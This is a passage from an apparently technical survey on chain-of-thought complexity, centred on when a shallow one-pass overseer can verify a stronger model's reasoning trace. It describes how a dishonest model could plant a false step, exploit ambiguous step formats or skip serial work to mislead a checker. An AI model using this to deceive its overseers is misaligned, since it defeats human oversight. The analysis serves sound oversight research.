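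Extra width helps at a fixed chain length. With n² tokens, for example, a model of polynomial width can solve more problems than one whose width grows with log n. If the chain can have any polynomial length, the wider model has no advantage.

### How short can a chain be?

The time a problem requires gives one lower bound on chain length. A forward pass over n tokens takes about n² operations, so a problem that needs time t(n) needs a chain of at least about t(n)/n² tokens. NP-hard problems therefore have no polynomial-length chains unless P = NP. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this bound is of little use for problems inside P, because hardly any unconditional lower bounds on time beyond linear are known.

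*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves stronger bounds for transformers with unique hard attention, where each head copies from a single position. The proofs don't rely on any conjecture.

| Task | Tokens needed, up to a constant factor | A chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | The parity after each bit |
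| Middle digit of the product of two N-bit numbers | N | N log N tokens, using the Fourier transform |
| Median of N numbers | N | The lower half of the numbers, in order |
| Reachability with E links between V points, no cycles | E log V | A search outwards from the start |

The proof fixes some of the input bits and shows that a short chain then cannot depend on most of the others. Fixed bits can determine which position a hard-attention head attends to. For instance, if a head attends to a 0 and one of the bits is fixed at 0, the head can attend to that bit whatever the others are. Amiri and colleagues show that fixing a small share of the input can make every vector in the network depend on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with N. Fixing a constant number of further bits then determines the first token of the chain, fixing a few more determines the second, and so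 on. If the chain is much shorter than N, all its tokens and the final answer are determined while most of the bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so no short chain can give the right answer every time.

This means that a regular language either is in AC0 and needs no chain, or needs a chain proportional to N. The shuffle problem is of the second kind, so under unique hard attention the chain worked out above is as short as possible, up to a constant factor. Shortening a chain by a constant factor can still work. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on the parity of up to 500 bits, the models still succeeded if the chain gave only every third running parity, but not if it gave far fewer. Filler tokens such as dots can't replace the chain's steps, because the number of dots needed would grow faster than any polynomial in N.

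All these bounds are worst-case and depend on the attention model. Tomlinson and colleagues instead assume that, wherever the text is cut in two, only a constant number of bits and a constant number of attended tokens can cross from the first part to the second. Parity then needs no chain, because the parity of the first part is a single bit. Majority needs a chain of at least about n tokens, because a count would have to cross the cut. Averaging attention reverses the majority result too, since it can compare two counts in one pass. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether, under a different attention model, a transformer could learn to solve their tasks with much shorter chains.

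Some hard problems can be solved with a short chain of thought even under the communication limit. For example, following k clues in a treasure hunt with n clues takes k tokens, because the model only has to write down each place it reaches.

In experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Tomlinson and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with the length of the input on majority, reachability and a task of finding matching triples. Accuracy was nearly perfect with reasoning and fell to chance without it. The token counts agree only loosely with the theory, though, because a model may write more than it needs. When they turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked for a written chain of 200 words, it still solved the largest reachability and triple problems almost perfectly.

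### Softmax, low precision and ordinary programs

Trained models use softmax attention, which spreads some weight over every position, and they round their numbers to 16 bits or fewer. The layer-norm hash works poorly under these conditions. For cells 999 and 1000, the inner product of the two vectors is about 5 × 10^(−13) below 1, while 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10^(−8) apart, so after rounding the model could not tell the cells apart.

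Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, avoid the search by simulating counter machines. These machines have no tape, only a few counters that they can raise, lower and compare with zero, but they can still compute anything a Turing machine can. To find a counter's value, the model only has to count how often the chain has raised and lowered it, which suits softmax attention. Because the construction goes through C-RASP, an idealised learning procedure trained on inputs up to some finite length is guaranteed to generalise to all lengths. For arbitrary inputs, the model also needs information about how far apart two positions are. The drawback is that encoding a whole tape in a few counters makes the chain exponentially longer.

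Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, keep the tape and let the model grow instead. Their transformer writes out the head position in binary at regular intervals and uses binary search to find the latest visit to a cell, with one layer for each round of the search. Every value it stores is −1, 0 or 1, so rounding causes little error. By their calculation, the commonly used 16-bit format is enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

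The next table compares the four constructions for a Turing machine that runs for t steps, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Attention | Bits per number | Size of the model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed head positions | Average-hard | log t | Fixed | t |
| Gates in the position encodings | Softmax | Constant | Width log t | t log t |
| Counters | Softmax | t | Fixed | Exponential in t |
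| Head positions in binary | Softmax | log log t | Depth and width log t | t |

Turing machines are themselves an inefficient way to run ordinary programs. A program can jump to any memory address in one step, but a Turing machine has to move its head there cell by cell, so t program steps can take t² machine steps. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the chain of thought record each memory write as an address and a value. The transformer then reads an address by attending to its latest entry. Each entry takes about log t tokens, or (log t)² if the program multiplies or divides. Ignoring constants, a million program steps would take about 20 million tokens, or 400 million with multiplication or division, compared with up to a trillion when simulating a Turing machine.

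Any chain with a fixed vocabulary needs at least log t tokens to write out a full memory word, so the method is close to optimal. But it requires either a model whose width grows with (log t)², a recurrent layer, or a chain of vectors instead of tokens. It is an open question whether a standard transformer of fixed width can do the same.

### Chains with summaries

An ordinary chain keeps everything it has written, so its context must be as long as the computation. Most computations need far less memory than time. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) let the model mark a finished piece of reasoning and its result, and the system then deletes the reasoning and keeps the result. They proved that if a Turing machine takes T steps and uses S cells of tape, a transformer working this way can simulate it by generating about T tokens in total, with a context of only about S tokens.

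If the model summarised after every step, it would write about S tokens each time, or T × S overall, but if it never summarised, the context would grow to T. The paper's rule is to summarise once the summary would be less than half as long as the current text, which consists of the previous summary and the new steps. Summing this bound over the whole run shows that all the summaries together are no longer than the input and the steps combined.

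With polynomial context, ordinary chains can solve only problems in P, while chains with summaries can solve everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only polynomial memory, however long they take. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger than P, though nobody has proved it. One of its hardest problems is evaluating true/false formulas with alternating "for some" and "for every" conditions. On such formulas with ten variables, deletion cut the longest text the model had to hold from 151,661 tokens to 649.

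Brösamle and Eckstein extended the simulation with summaries to softmax attention and low precision, using a model whose size depends on the memory used, not the running time. They then trained transformers to imitate a search algorithm on difficult Sudokus. Six layers were enough with summaries, but models of that size without summaries did badly when the training chains ran to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, as their theory would suggest. A 12-layer model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between one and nine million tokens.

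Because of the deletions, a checker that receives only the final segment cannot confirm the steps that led to the last summary. Someone has to keep the deleted text for the whole chain to serve as a trace.

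## When can one forward pass check a complete chain of reasoning?

A transformer that writes a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve every problem in P. An overseer limited to a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0, so if TC0 and P differ, it cannot solve some problems in P, regardless of training. It can still check solutions to those problems if the chain shows every step in a suitable format. Each step then needs only a small test, and all the tests can run in parallel before one AND gate combines their results, so the depth of the check stays constant however long the chain is.

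### A false fourth line

In the shuffle example, suppose the stronger model writes E D B C A as its fourth line instead of E D C B A, then carries out the remaining four shuffles correctly. The checker tests each line against the line above it.

| Test | Line above | Shuffle | Correct result | Line written | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E | Swap the first two | B A C D E | B A C D E | yes |
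| 2 | B A C D E | Move the first to the end | A C D E B | A C D E B | yes |
| 3 | A C D E B | Swap the second and fourth | A E D C B | A E D C B | yes |
| 4 | A E D C B | Move the first to the end | E D C B A | E D B C A | no |
| 5 | E D B C A | Swap the first two | D E B C A | D E B C A | yes |
| 6 | D E B C A | Reverse the last three | D E A C B | D E A C B | yes |
| 7 | D E A C B | Move the first to the end | E A C B D | E A C B D | yes |
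| 8 | E A C B D | Swap the first and last | D A C B E | D A C B E | yes |

Lines 5 to 8 each follow from the line above, so only test 4 fails. That one failure makes the AND output 0, so the checker rejects the trace.

These tests catch every wrong answer, wherever a dishonest model puts the false step. If the starting row is right and the last line is wrong, some line is the first wrong one. The line above it is right, so applying the shuffle to the line above gives the right arrangement. That differs from what the model wrote, so the test fails.

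Each test involves two arrangements and one shuffle, about 21 bits, so a circuit can store the results in a table of fixed size. The lookup has depth three, and the final AND brings the total to four. The circuit needs no majority gates, so the check is in AC0. Even on long lists of A5 shuffles, where a one-pass model can hardly beat guessing if TC0 ≠ NC1, the same model can judge every full trace correctly.

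An idealised transformer needs only two layers to check a complete chain. At each written line, the first layer retrieves the line above and the matching shuffle, and its feed-forward part sets a flag to 1 if the test fails. The second layer averages the flags. The average is 0 if all n tests pass and at least 1/n otherwise, which a log-precision model can distinguish from 0.

### Checking any computation

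The same method works for every Turing machine that runs in polynomial time. *Towards a Characterization of Counting and Alternating Classes* (Antonelli and Skapinakis, 2026) gives a short proof of this older result. The trace in the proof is a grid with one row for each moment of the run. Each row contains the symbol in every tape cell, a mark on the head's cell, and the machine's state. The grid below is for the machine from the previous section, which replaces ab with cb. Brackets mark the head.

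| Time | State | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "start" | [a] | a | b |
| 1 | "seen an a" | a | [a] | b |
| 2 | "seen an a" | a | a | [b] |
| 3 | "go back" | a | [a] | b |
| 4 | "halt" | a | [c] | b |

The checker confirms that the top row shows the input, with the head in its starting position and the machine in its start state, and that the bottom row is in an accepting state. It also checks every block of two rows by three cells, together with the states of those two rows, against the machine's rules. Fixed symbols mark both ends of the tape, so the edges don't need a special case.

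These small blocks are enough because in one step a Turing machine can rewrite only the cell under the head and move the head by at most one cell. The correct content of a cell at the next step therefore depends only on that cell, its two neighbours and the state. At time 3 the state is "go back" and the head is on an a, so the machine must write c, stay where it is and halt. The bottom row, for time 4, matches this. If the b in cell 3 had also become an a in that row, the block would fail, because cells without the head must stay the same.

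Antonelli and Skapinakis use three bits per cell, so a run of r steps takes about 3r² bits. A thousand steps take about three million bits and a million block tests. Each test depends on a fixed number of bits, so the circuit again needs only a table lookup for each test, followed by one AND. Checking the grid is therefore in AC0, even though producing it can be as hard as any problem in P.

The chains in Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation are much shorter because they list only the changes. A thousand steps take about a thousand tokens instead of a million cells. The checker must then reconstruct the symbol the machine read at each step. It can do this for all the steps in parallel, but locating the head requires counting its moves, so this check needs majority gates and belongs to TC0. A weaker checker can therefore be enough if the trace is longer.

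For some problems, we can prove that checking is easier than solving without relying on any conjecture. Parity, for example, is provably outside AC0, but an AC0 circuit can verify any answer that comes with a trace of the parity after each bit. For the string 1011, the trace would be odd, odd, even, odd. Each entry should differ from the one before exactly when the current bit is 1, and the circuit can test all the entries in parallel.

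### Claims with short certificates

Every yes answer to a problem in NP has a short certificate. For example, the factors 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 is not prime. However, checking a certificate may take many sequential steps, and AC0 circuits cannot even multiply two long numbers.

The prover can solve this by doing the checking too and writing it down. The new certificate is the old one plus a complete record of the program's run on it. In the example, the prover would add the long multiplication, 581 + 7,470 = 8,051, with every digit and carry. The shallow checker then only has to confirm that the record is a valid run ending in acceptance. If the program takes r steps, the record has about r² cells, so the new certificate still has polynomial length.

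A problem is therefore in NP exactly when its yes answers have polynomial-length certificates that an AC0 circuit can check. Antonelli and Skapinakis build on this when they describe NP as a search, over all strings of a certain length, for one that passes an AC0 test, so that all the difficulty is in the search. The result helps an overseer only if the stronger model can find a certificate. It does not cover claims with no known short certificate, such as that three colours are too few for a particular map.

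Often the original certificate can be used unchanged. A checker can confirm a map colouring by comparing the colours on both sides of every border in parallel. *Small Depth Proof Systems* (Krebs, Limaye and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a true/false assignment that satisfies a formula, which an AC0 circuit can also check directly.

Krebs and colleagues also study even weaker circuits, in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. Such a circuit cannot combine n verdicts into one, so they instead define a proof system as a circuit that takes in a proof and outputs the claim it proves. The circuit must output every true claim for some proof (completeness) and must never output a false claim, whatever the input (soundness). For these circuits, the difficulty of solving a problem is a poor guide to whether it has a proof system. At least one NP-complete problem,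 meaning one of the hardest in NP, has one, but the set of strings that contain exactly one 1 does not, although AC0 circuits can recognise that set without any proof. Increasing the depth to about log log n, which is between four and five for a million symbols, is enough to give every regular language a proof system.

### Chains of deductions

Written arguments look more like a series of conclusions, each drawn from earlier ones, than like the run of a machine. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training* models them as paths through a graph, where each node is a statement and an edge from one statement to another means that the second follows from the first. A valid argument is a path from the premises to the conclusion.

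The paper proves that checking such a route is in TC0. If the prompt lists the links, the circuit compares each consecutive pair of statements with every listed link in parallel, and an OR gate for each pair outputs whether any link matched. For a route with 100 steps in a network with 10,000 links, this takes a million comparisons. A single AND gate then tests whether every pair matched and the route starts and ends in the right places.

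TC0 is only an upper bound on what one forward pass can compute, so this does not yet show that a transformer can do the check. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training* closes this gap with a lemma stating that constant-depth transformers can run any TC0 circuit if their vectors can grow polynomially with the input length. The blank tokens described earlier let a model with shorter vectors do the same.

Finding a route is harder than checking one. Deciding whether a route exists is NL-complete, so no one-pass transformer can do it in general unless TC0 = NL. The paper also proves that the search is at least as hard as every problem in P when a statement may need several premises at once, as in "if it rains and the roof leaks, the floor gets wet". But its proof about checking covers only routes where each statement follows from a single earlier one, so the two results apply to different kinds of argument.

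An easy way to repair the mismatch is to write the trace as a numbered list in which each line is either a given fact or the conclusion of a given rule, and each derived line cites its rule and the lines that supply the rule's conditions. The checker can then look up every citation in parallel and combine the results with one AND. It must also confirm that each cited line comes before the line that cites it. Otherwise, if the given rules run in both directions, a trace could derive "the roof leaks" from "the floor is wet" and the reverse, and both lines would pass their own tests without any support from the given facts.

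### What a trace needs

He and colleagues apply this reasoning to process reward models, which score the steps of another model's solution. They argue that a single-pass reward model can check a chain only if the chain is locally checkable, meaning that each step is a shallow consequence of the input and a bounded number of earlier steps.

So the trace must include anything that would take serial work to restore. A checker can bridge a missing line in the shuffle trace by composing two shuffles itself. But if the number of consecutive missing lines grows with the length of the list, the checker may have to redo the work that the trace was supposed to record.

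Limiting how many earlier steps each step can depend on keeps each test small, and naming those steps means the checker doesn't have to search for them. If a line in a thousand-line proof is marked only as following from two of the lines above, the checker may have to try about half a million pairs, which a circuit can still do in parallel. If the line may depend on any number of unnamed lines, there are up to 2^1000 combinations. The limit is stricter than necessary, though. TC0 circuits can add, so they can check a line that gives the total of all the numbers above it, even though that line depends on every earlier line.

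The format must also be unambiguous. "Swap the second and fourth" could mean the objects now in those places, or B and D, which started there. Applied to A C D E B, the first reading gives A E D C B and the second gives A C B E D. If a checker accepts either reading at every step, the stronger model can switch between them to reach a particular answer. Ordinary language allows the same switching, because words like "it" and "large" can change meaning between lines. Each step may then be valid under some reading, even though no single reading makes them all valid.

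Finally, local tests don't check the premises. If the trace begins with a miscopied list of shuffles, all its steps can be valid and its answer still wrong. The checker can catch this by comparing the copy with the original list in the prompt. A premise about the world can't be checked against the prompt, so the checker has to recall the relevant fact or look it up.

The theorems also assume that every test is exact. With a single AND, one wrong test result can make the whole verdict wrong. If each test wrongly rejects a valid step 1% of the time, independently of the others, a flawless eight-step trace passes 92% of the time, but a flawless thousand-step trace passes only about once in 23,000 tries.

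### Reading off an answer

He and colleagues derive their condition from a result they call the Locality theorem. It concerns the moment when a model has finished its chain and gives its answer. Let Φ be any shallow procedure that alters the chain first, for instance by cutting it short or putting its sentences in a different order. Φ may also leave the chain as it is. The theorem is then

accuracy of the model after Φ ≤ dec(Φ)

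where dec(Φ) is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach when it receives the question and the altered chain. The circuit has the same kind of limits as in the definition of the ceiling, and here they depend only on the model. The proof is brief. The model gives its answer in one forward pass, so the model at that moment is itself a shallow circuit, and the best such circuit must do at least as well. If Φ erases the chain, dec(Φ) can be no higher than the ceiling of the task.

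The serial part of the work is therefore over when the chain ends. A circuit that cannot do long reasoning could match the model's accuracy by reading the chain, whatever that accuracy is.

Reading an answer off a chain is easier than checking that the answer is right. For the false shuffle trace, a circuit that copies the last line outputs D A C B E despite the error in line 4. The Locality theorem is about average accuracy over the chains that a particular model writes. If that model's answers are right 90% of the time, so are the copying circuit's, but the circuit doesn't identify the wrong 10%. An overseer has to reject bad traces, including those that a model wrote to mislead it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any shallow circuit can do that.

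In experiments by He and colleagues, models relied heavily on finding where the chain states the answer. The researchers shuffled the sentences in each chain and made four open-weight reasoning models answer immediately. On sets of competition mathematics problems, accuracy changed by at most 4.5 percentage points. Shuffling individual tokens instead lowered accuracy to the level of an empty chain. When the researchers kept only the first half of each chain from Qwen3-32B on one set, the model got 33% of the problems right, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. A model that answers well from shuffled sentences is unlikely to be following the argument step by step, as a checker would have to.

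### Formal proofs

Formal mathematics comes closest to meeting all these conditions in practice. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. Lean translates each proof into one large expression that spells out every inference, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks that expression against a fixed set of rules.

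Suppose the library contains a proof that the square of every even number is even. Applying it to 6 gives a proof of "if 6 is even, then 6² is even". Applying that proof to a proof that 6 is even gives a proof that 6² is even. At the second application, the kernel checks that the proof supplied is a proof of "6 is even". Larger proofs consist of many such applications, each of which refers to its parts explicitly.

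The kernel does not have to find the proof or judge its strategy. Everything outside the kernel can be unreliable, including the AI that wrote the proof and Lean's own search tools, because a faulty inference produces an expression that breaks one of the rules. Only the kernel has to be trusted, and programmers have written independent kernels that can recheck the same proofs.

However, Lean's kernel is not a constant-depth checker. It sometimes has to calculate to confirm that two expressions mean the same thing, such as 2^10 and 1024, and a short proof can require a long calculation. By the Turing machine result, a shallow circuit could check a written record of the kernel's full run, including these calculations. The kernel is weaker than the prover because it does not search and has no mathematical knowledge beyond its rules and the definitions it receives.

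In the autumn of 2026, AI systems used Lean for proofs of some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991 and which limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the models finished the proof on 18 October and had formalized it in Lean by the next day. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, can establish that a theorem is true before anyone knows why. When OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described its manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

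On 24 November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, the counterparts of polygons and flat-sided solids in any number of dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, defines it as the claim that any two corners of a polytope are joined by a path whose number of edges is at most polynomial in the number of dimensions and facets (flat sides). Sophie Huiberts works on the simplex method, an algorithm closely tied to the conjecture. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, she writes that she has not looked at the proof but believes the result because it has a Lean certificate. She adds, on the word of an AI, that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. No computer could store its coordinates, but Lean's kernel only has to check the argument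 that such a polytope exists.

People trust a proof much less when it has no formal version. OpenAI warns in its notes to the *OpenAI Math Collection* that some of the results it has not formalised "could have issues". By contrast, Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean all but guarantees the correctness of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

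The kernel guarantees that the formal statement has been proved, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. Lean's conventions can differ from what mathematicians expect. It sets 3 − 5 to 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may make a different claim in Lean. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof of a worthless theorem. A proof can also rest on an extra axiom that its author added. Popular AI (2026) asked what the formal statement covers when OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

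Even so, finding out what Lean has confirmed takes far less reading. The release described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists its twelve main theorems, with the location and axioms of each, so a reader can study those statements and the definitions they use instead of 249 pages.

The formal statement can also be correct but narrower than the announcement. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the theorem Lean accepted establishes one counterexample, while the papers claim infinitely many.

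## What happens when the written reasoning skips steps?

Suppose the stronger model works through the eight shuffles but writes down only the fourth and eighth arrangements, E D C B A and D A B C E. To check the second line, a checker has to combine shuffles 5 to 8 itself. The unwritten work between two lines is a gap. Whether one forward pass can check the trace depends on how much serial work its gaps contain.

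He et al. make this argument about process reward models. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such a model can use the problem and all the earlier steps when scoring a step. These only lead up to the gap, though, and can't replace the missing work. If that work is too serial for one pass, a one-pass reward model cannot grade the step that follows. He et al. add that when a trace contains only its conclusion, any shallow verifier would also be a shallow solver, but this is true only for some kinds of answer.

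### When checking an answer means finding it

For yes-or-no questions, finding the answer takes no more circuit depth than checking a claimed one. Suppose a circuit correctly judges any claimed answer to the question of whether a list of shuffles returns the objects to their starting order. If we fix the claimed answer to "yes", the circuit accepts exactly when the true answer is yes, so the same circuit solves the question.

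The claim also holds when the number of possible answers is at most polynomial in n, because we can run a copy of the verifier on each possible answer in parallel and output the answer that passes. For example, to find the final arrangement of five objects, we can run 120 copies, one for each possible arrangement.

A solver built from an imperfect verifier is less reliable. If the verifier wrongly accepts each false arrangement 1% of the time, the 119 false ones produce about 1.2 false acceptances per list. The argument that turns a verifier into a solver therefore does not rule out a shallow checker that is useful but inexact. For A5 shuffles, the result by Miles and Viola described earlier does rule it out if TC0 ≠ NC1. For any fixed claimed total, a shallow checker must accept lists almost exactly as often when the claim is true as when it is false. On long random lists, a one-pass overseer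 that accepts 90% of true claims would also accept about 90% of false ones.

Long answers are different, because there can be too many to try. If the task is to give the parity after every bit of an n-bit string, there are 2^n possible answers. As in the previous section, an AC0 circuit can't produce the correct answer, but it can check a proposed one because the answer includes every intermediate step.

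*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives another example, logical formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment of true and false. A verifier can quickly substitute an assignment into the formula, but finding the assignment may be infeasible. The paper also describes a kind of verifier that we can use to find the solution. If a verifier accepts only one trace and rejects any departure from it at the first wrong step, we can write that trace by trying every possible next step and keeping the one that passes. This solver needs as many rounds as the trace has steps, so it is serial even if the verifier is shallow. The method doesn't work with a verifier that judges only complete assignments, because such a verifier can't check the first variable's value on its own.

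### How wide a gap can one pass bridge?

He et al. do not say how many steps a trace can skip before a one-pass checker can no longer verify it. For shuffles of five objects, we can derive an answer from standard results about circuits. A circuit can check all the gaps between written lines in parallel, so whether it can verify the trace depends on how many shuffles each gap contains.

| Shuffles from one written line to the next | Can a constant-depth circuit check the trace? |
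|---|---|
| Up to (log n)^k, for some fixed k | Yes |
| More than every power of log n, less than every power of n | Unknown, even assuming TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| n^ε, for some fixed ε above 0 | Not if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

If the gap spans log n shuffles, a lookup table is enough. There are 120^(log n) possible lists of that length, or about n^6.9, so a table with the total effect of each one has polynomial size. The polynomial is large, though. For a list of a million shuffles, even a table with n² (a trillion) entries covers gaps of only five shuffles.

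For a gap of (log n)² shuffles, the circuit divides the gap into log n blocks of log n shuffles each. It looks up the effect of every block in parallel, then combines the log n results with one more lookup. Each further round of lookups multiplies the gap the circuit can cover by log n, so k rounds cover (log n)^k shuffles. The circuit's depth grows with k but not with n.

The same division into blocks works for parity, where the numbers are smaller. *Separating Circuits* (2021) gives a circuit of depth d that computes the parity of m bits with at most m × 2^(m^(1/(d−1))) gates. The next table applies this formula to gaps in a string of 1,024 bits, so log n is 10.

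| Depth | Bits in the gap | Gates needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10,240 |
| 3 | 100 | 102,400 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,024,000 |

At depth 4, a single gap covers almost the whole string, so at realistic lengths a gap that counts as narrow in theory can be as wide as the problem.

The method fails when the gap grows as a power of n. Suppose shallow circuits could check gaps of √n shuffles. They could then compute the total of any √n shuffles by trying all 120 possible totals. For a list of 10,000 shuffles, they could split the list into 100 blocks of 100, find every block's total in parallel, and then combine the 100 totals in the same way. Two rounds of constant depth would solve the whole word problem, so TC0 would equal NC1. Gaps of n^(1/10) would require ten rounds, which is still a constant.

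*Amplifying Lower Bounds by Means of Self-Reducibility* (Allender and Koucký, 2009) studies problems that break down into smaller copies of themselves in this way. It shows that such a problem has polynomial-size TC0 circuits only if, for every ε above 0, it has TC0 circuits with about n^(1+ε) wires. *Uniform Derandomization from Pathetic Lower Bounds* combines this result with a way to disguise a list of shuffles as a random one. If someone proved that the word problem needs, say, n^1.01 wires at every constant depth, then polynomial-size TC0 circuits would fail on it both in the worst case and on average.

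The middle row of the first table covers widths such as 2^√(log n). To bridge a gap that wide, shallow circuits would have to solve the word problem with somewhat more than polynomially many gates, which the usual conjecture doesn't rule out. Parity at constant precision has no unknown region. *A Satisfiability Algorithm for AC0* (Impagliazzo, Matthews and Paturi, 2011) bounds how closely a constant-depth circuit can match parity. By that bound, an AC0 checker does hardly better than guessing once the gap is wider than every power of log n.

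The number of missing steps is a good measure here only because shuffles of five objects seem to allow no shortcut. If a trace adds numbers modulo 60, a TC0 checker can bridge a gap of any length, because it can add all the numbers at once. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026) randomly deleted half the steps or half the tokens from reasoning traces, and models given the remainder still answered well. This suggests that many steps missing from real traces hide no necessary work. But the study tested whether models reached the right answer, which may still have been in the remaining text, not whether they could tell a valid trace from a faulty one.

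### What small transformers can bridge

He and colleagues measured how many shuffles a transformer can track in one forward pass in practice. They trained small transformers on lists of A5 shuffles to output the running total at every position. The tracked prefix is the longest opening stretch of the list in which the model gets the total right at least 90% of the time at every position.

| Layers | Tracked prefix, in shuffles |
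|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

With two or four layers, the prefix stayed about the same length however long the list was. Doubling the number of layers made the prefix nearly four times as long. Combining shuffles in pairs could in principle do better, since each additional round doubles the number of shuffles covered. However, the lists in this comparison had at most 128 shuffles, which may have limited the eight-layer result.

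These models computed totals rather than checking them. An exact checker could also compute the total by trying all 60 candidates, so the two abilities go together. The length of the tracked prefix is therefore a reasonable estimate of the widest gap that an overseer of the same size, trained specifically for this task, could judge in one pass.

In a second experiment, four-layer models were trained to write only every k-th running total for lists of 16 to 128 shuffles. Accuracy was perfect when the models wrote every total, but no better than guessing for any larger k, including 2. He and colleagues conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but a chain with every second total also grows with the input. A lack of capacity can't explain the failures either, since four layers can track about 30 shuffles.

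The problem probably lies in training. In the first experiment, the models saw the correct total at every position, while here they saw only the totals that the chain contained. Skipping one total also means that each step combines three group elements instead of two, so the model has 216,000 cases to learn instead of 3,600. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) proves that when a problem's intermediate steps are indispensable, skipping them forces the model to learn more complex dependencies, and the learning signal fades exponentially as that complexity grows. That explains failure at large k better than failure at k = 2. Skipping steps also doesn't always prevent learning, because Amiri and colleagues successfully trained models on chains that contained only every third running parity.

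### Letting the checker write its own chain

When the written reasoning skips a large step, an overseer can still check it by reasoning before giving a verdict. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls models that do this generative verifiers. They write feedback in ordinary language along with a score, and the survey suggests studying verification as a reasoning problem in its own right.

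The overseer then has to write the tokens that the stronger model left out. The table shows how many tokens this takes for a list of 1,000 shuffles if the overseer writes one arrangement per token and works through every unwritten shuffle.

| Lines in the trace | Shuffles per line | Overseer's longest chain | Overseer's total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | None needed | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
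| 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The total is the same for any incomplete trace, but the waiting time depends on how many lines are written. With ten written lines, the overseer can run ten chains in parallel, each starting from the line before its gap, whereas it has to run a single chain of 1,000 tokens if it has only the final answer.

An overseer could use fewer tokens by advancing several shuffles with each one. He and colleagues conjecture that any log-precision transformer whose accuracy on A5 approaches 100% needs at least about n/log n tokens. This can be true only if the model's width is limited, because a model whose width grows polynomially in n has room for the lookup tables described above. It could then advance (log n)² shuffles per token and use fewer tokens than the conjectured minimum.

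*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of reasoning steps lets transformers solve additional problems. Checking a bare yes-or-no answer amounts to solving the problem, so for some problems, an overseer whose token budget grows slightly more slowly than the stronger model's cannot check all of that model's bare answers.

Trained models need far more than one token per shuffle. He and colleagues gave the A5 problem in words to Qwen3 models, open-weight models from 2025, describing each shuffle as a rotation of an object. The prompt listed the effect of every rotation. Without a chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right, even for four rotations. Reasoning helped only at 512 tokens or more, which is 128 per rotation for a series of four. With up to 2,048 tokens, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, got 62% right for four rotations but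 only 7.5% for twelve. An overseer with that accuracy would often reject a correct line because of its own mistake.

### Why a vote among short checks is not enough

Running many short checks in parallel and taking a majority vote is faster than writing one long chain, but if each check writes a fixed number of tokens, the vote has the same limit on A5 shuffles as a single pass. Each check is a constant-depth circuit, running polynomially many of them in parallel adds no depth, and counting the votes adds only one majority gate, so the whole procedure is still a constant-depth circuit.

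In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study a problem in which a starting point in a network is connected to exactly one of two targets, and the model has to say which. They prove that one chain of thought of polynomial length always finds the answer. They also prove that if TC0 does not contain L, then for any polynomial number of fixed-length chains, there are networks on which the majority answer is right barely more than half the time.

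A majority vote helps only if the individual checks are already right more often than chance. If independent checks are right 51% of the time, tens of thousands of them give a reliable majority. The required number grows with the inverse square of the advantage over chance, so an advantage of one in a million requires about a trillion checks.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also show that the advantage over guessing can drop sharply when chains are too short. Their network has d stages in a row, each with a short route of l links and a long route of 2l links that look the same from the start. In their idealised model, a search can only look up the neighbours of points it has already found. With slightly more than 2ld lookups, it almost always succeeds. With noticeably fewer than 1.5ld, its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with d, so a vote over such short searches would need exponentially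 many of them. The researchers acknowledge that they have not proved that transformers are limited to this kind of search.
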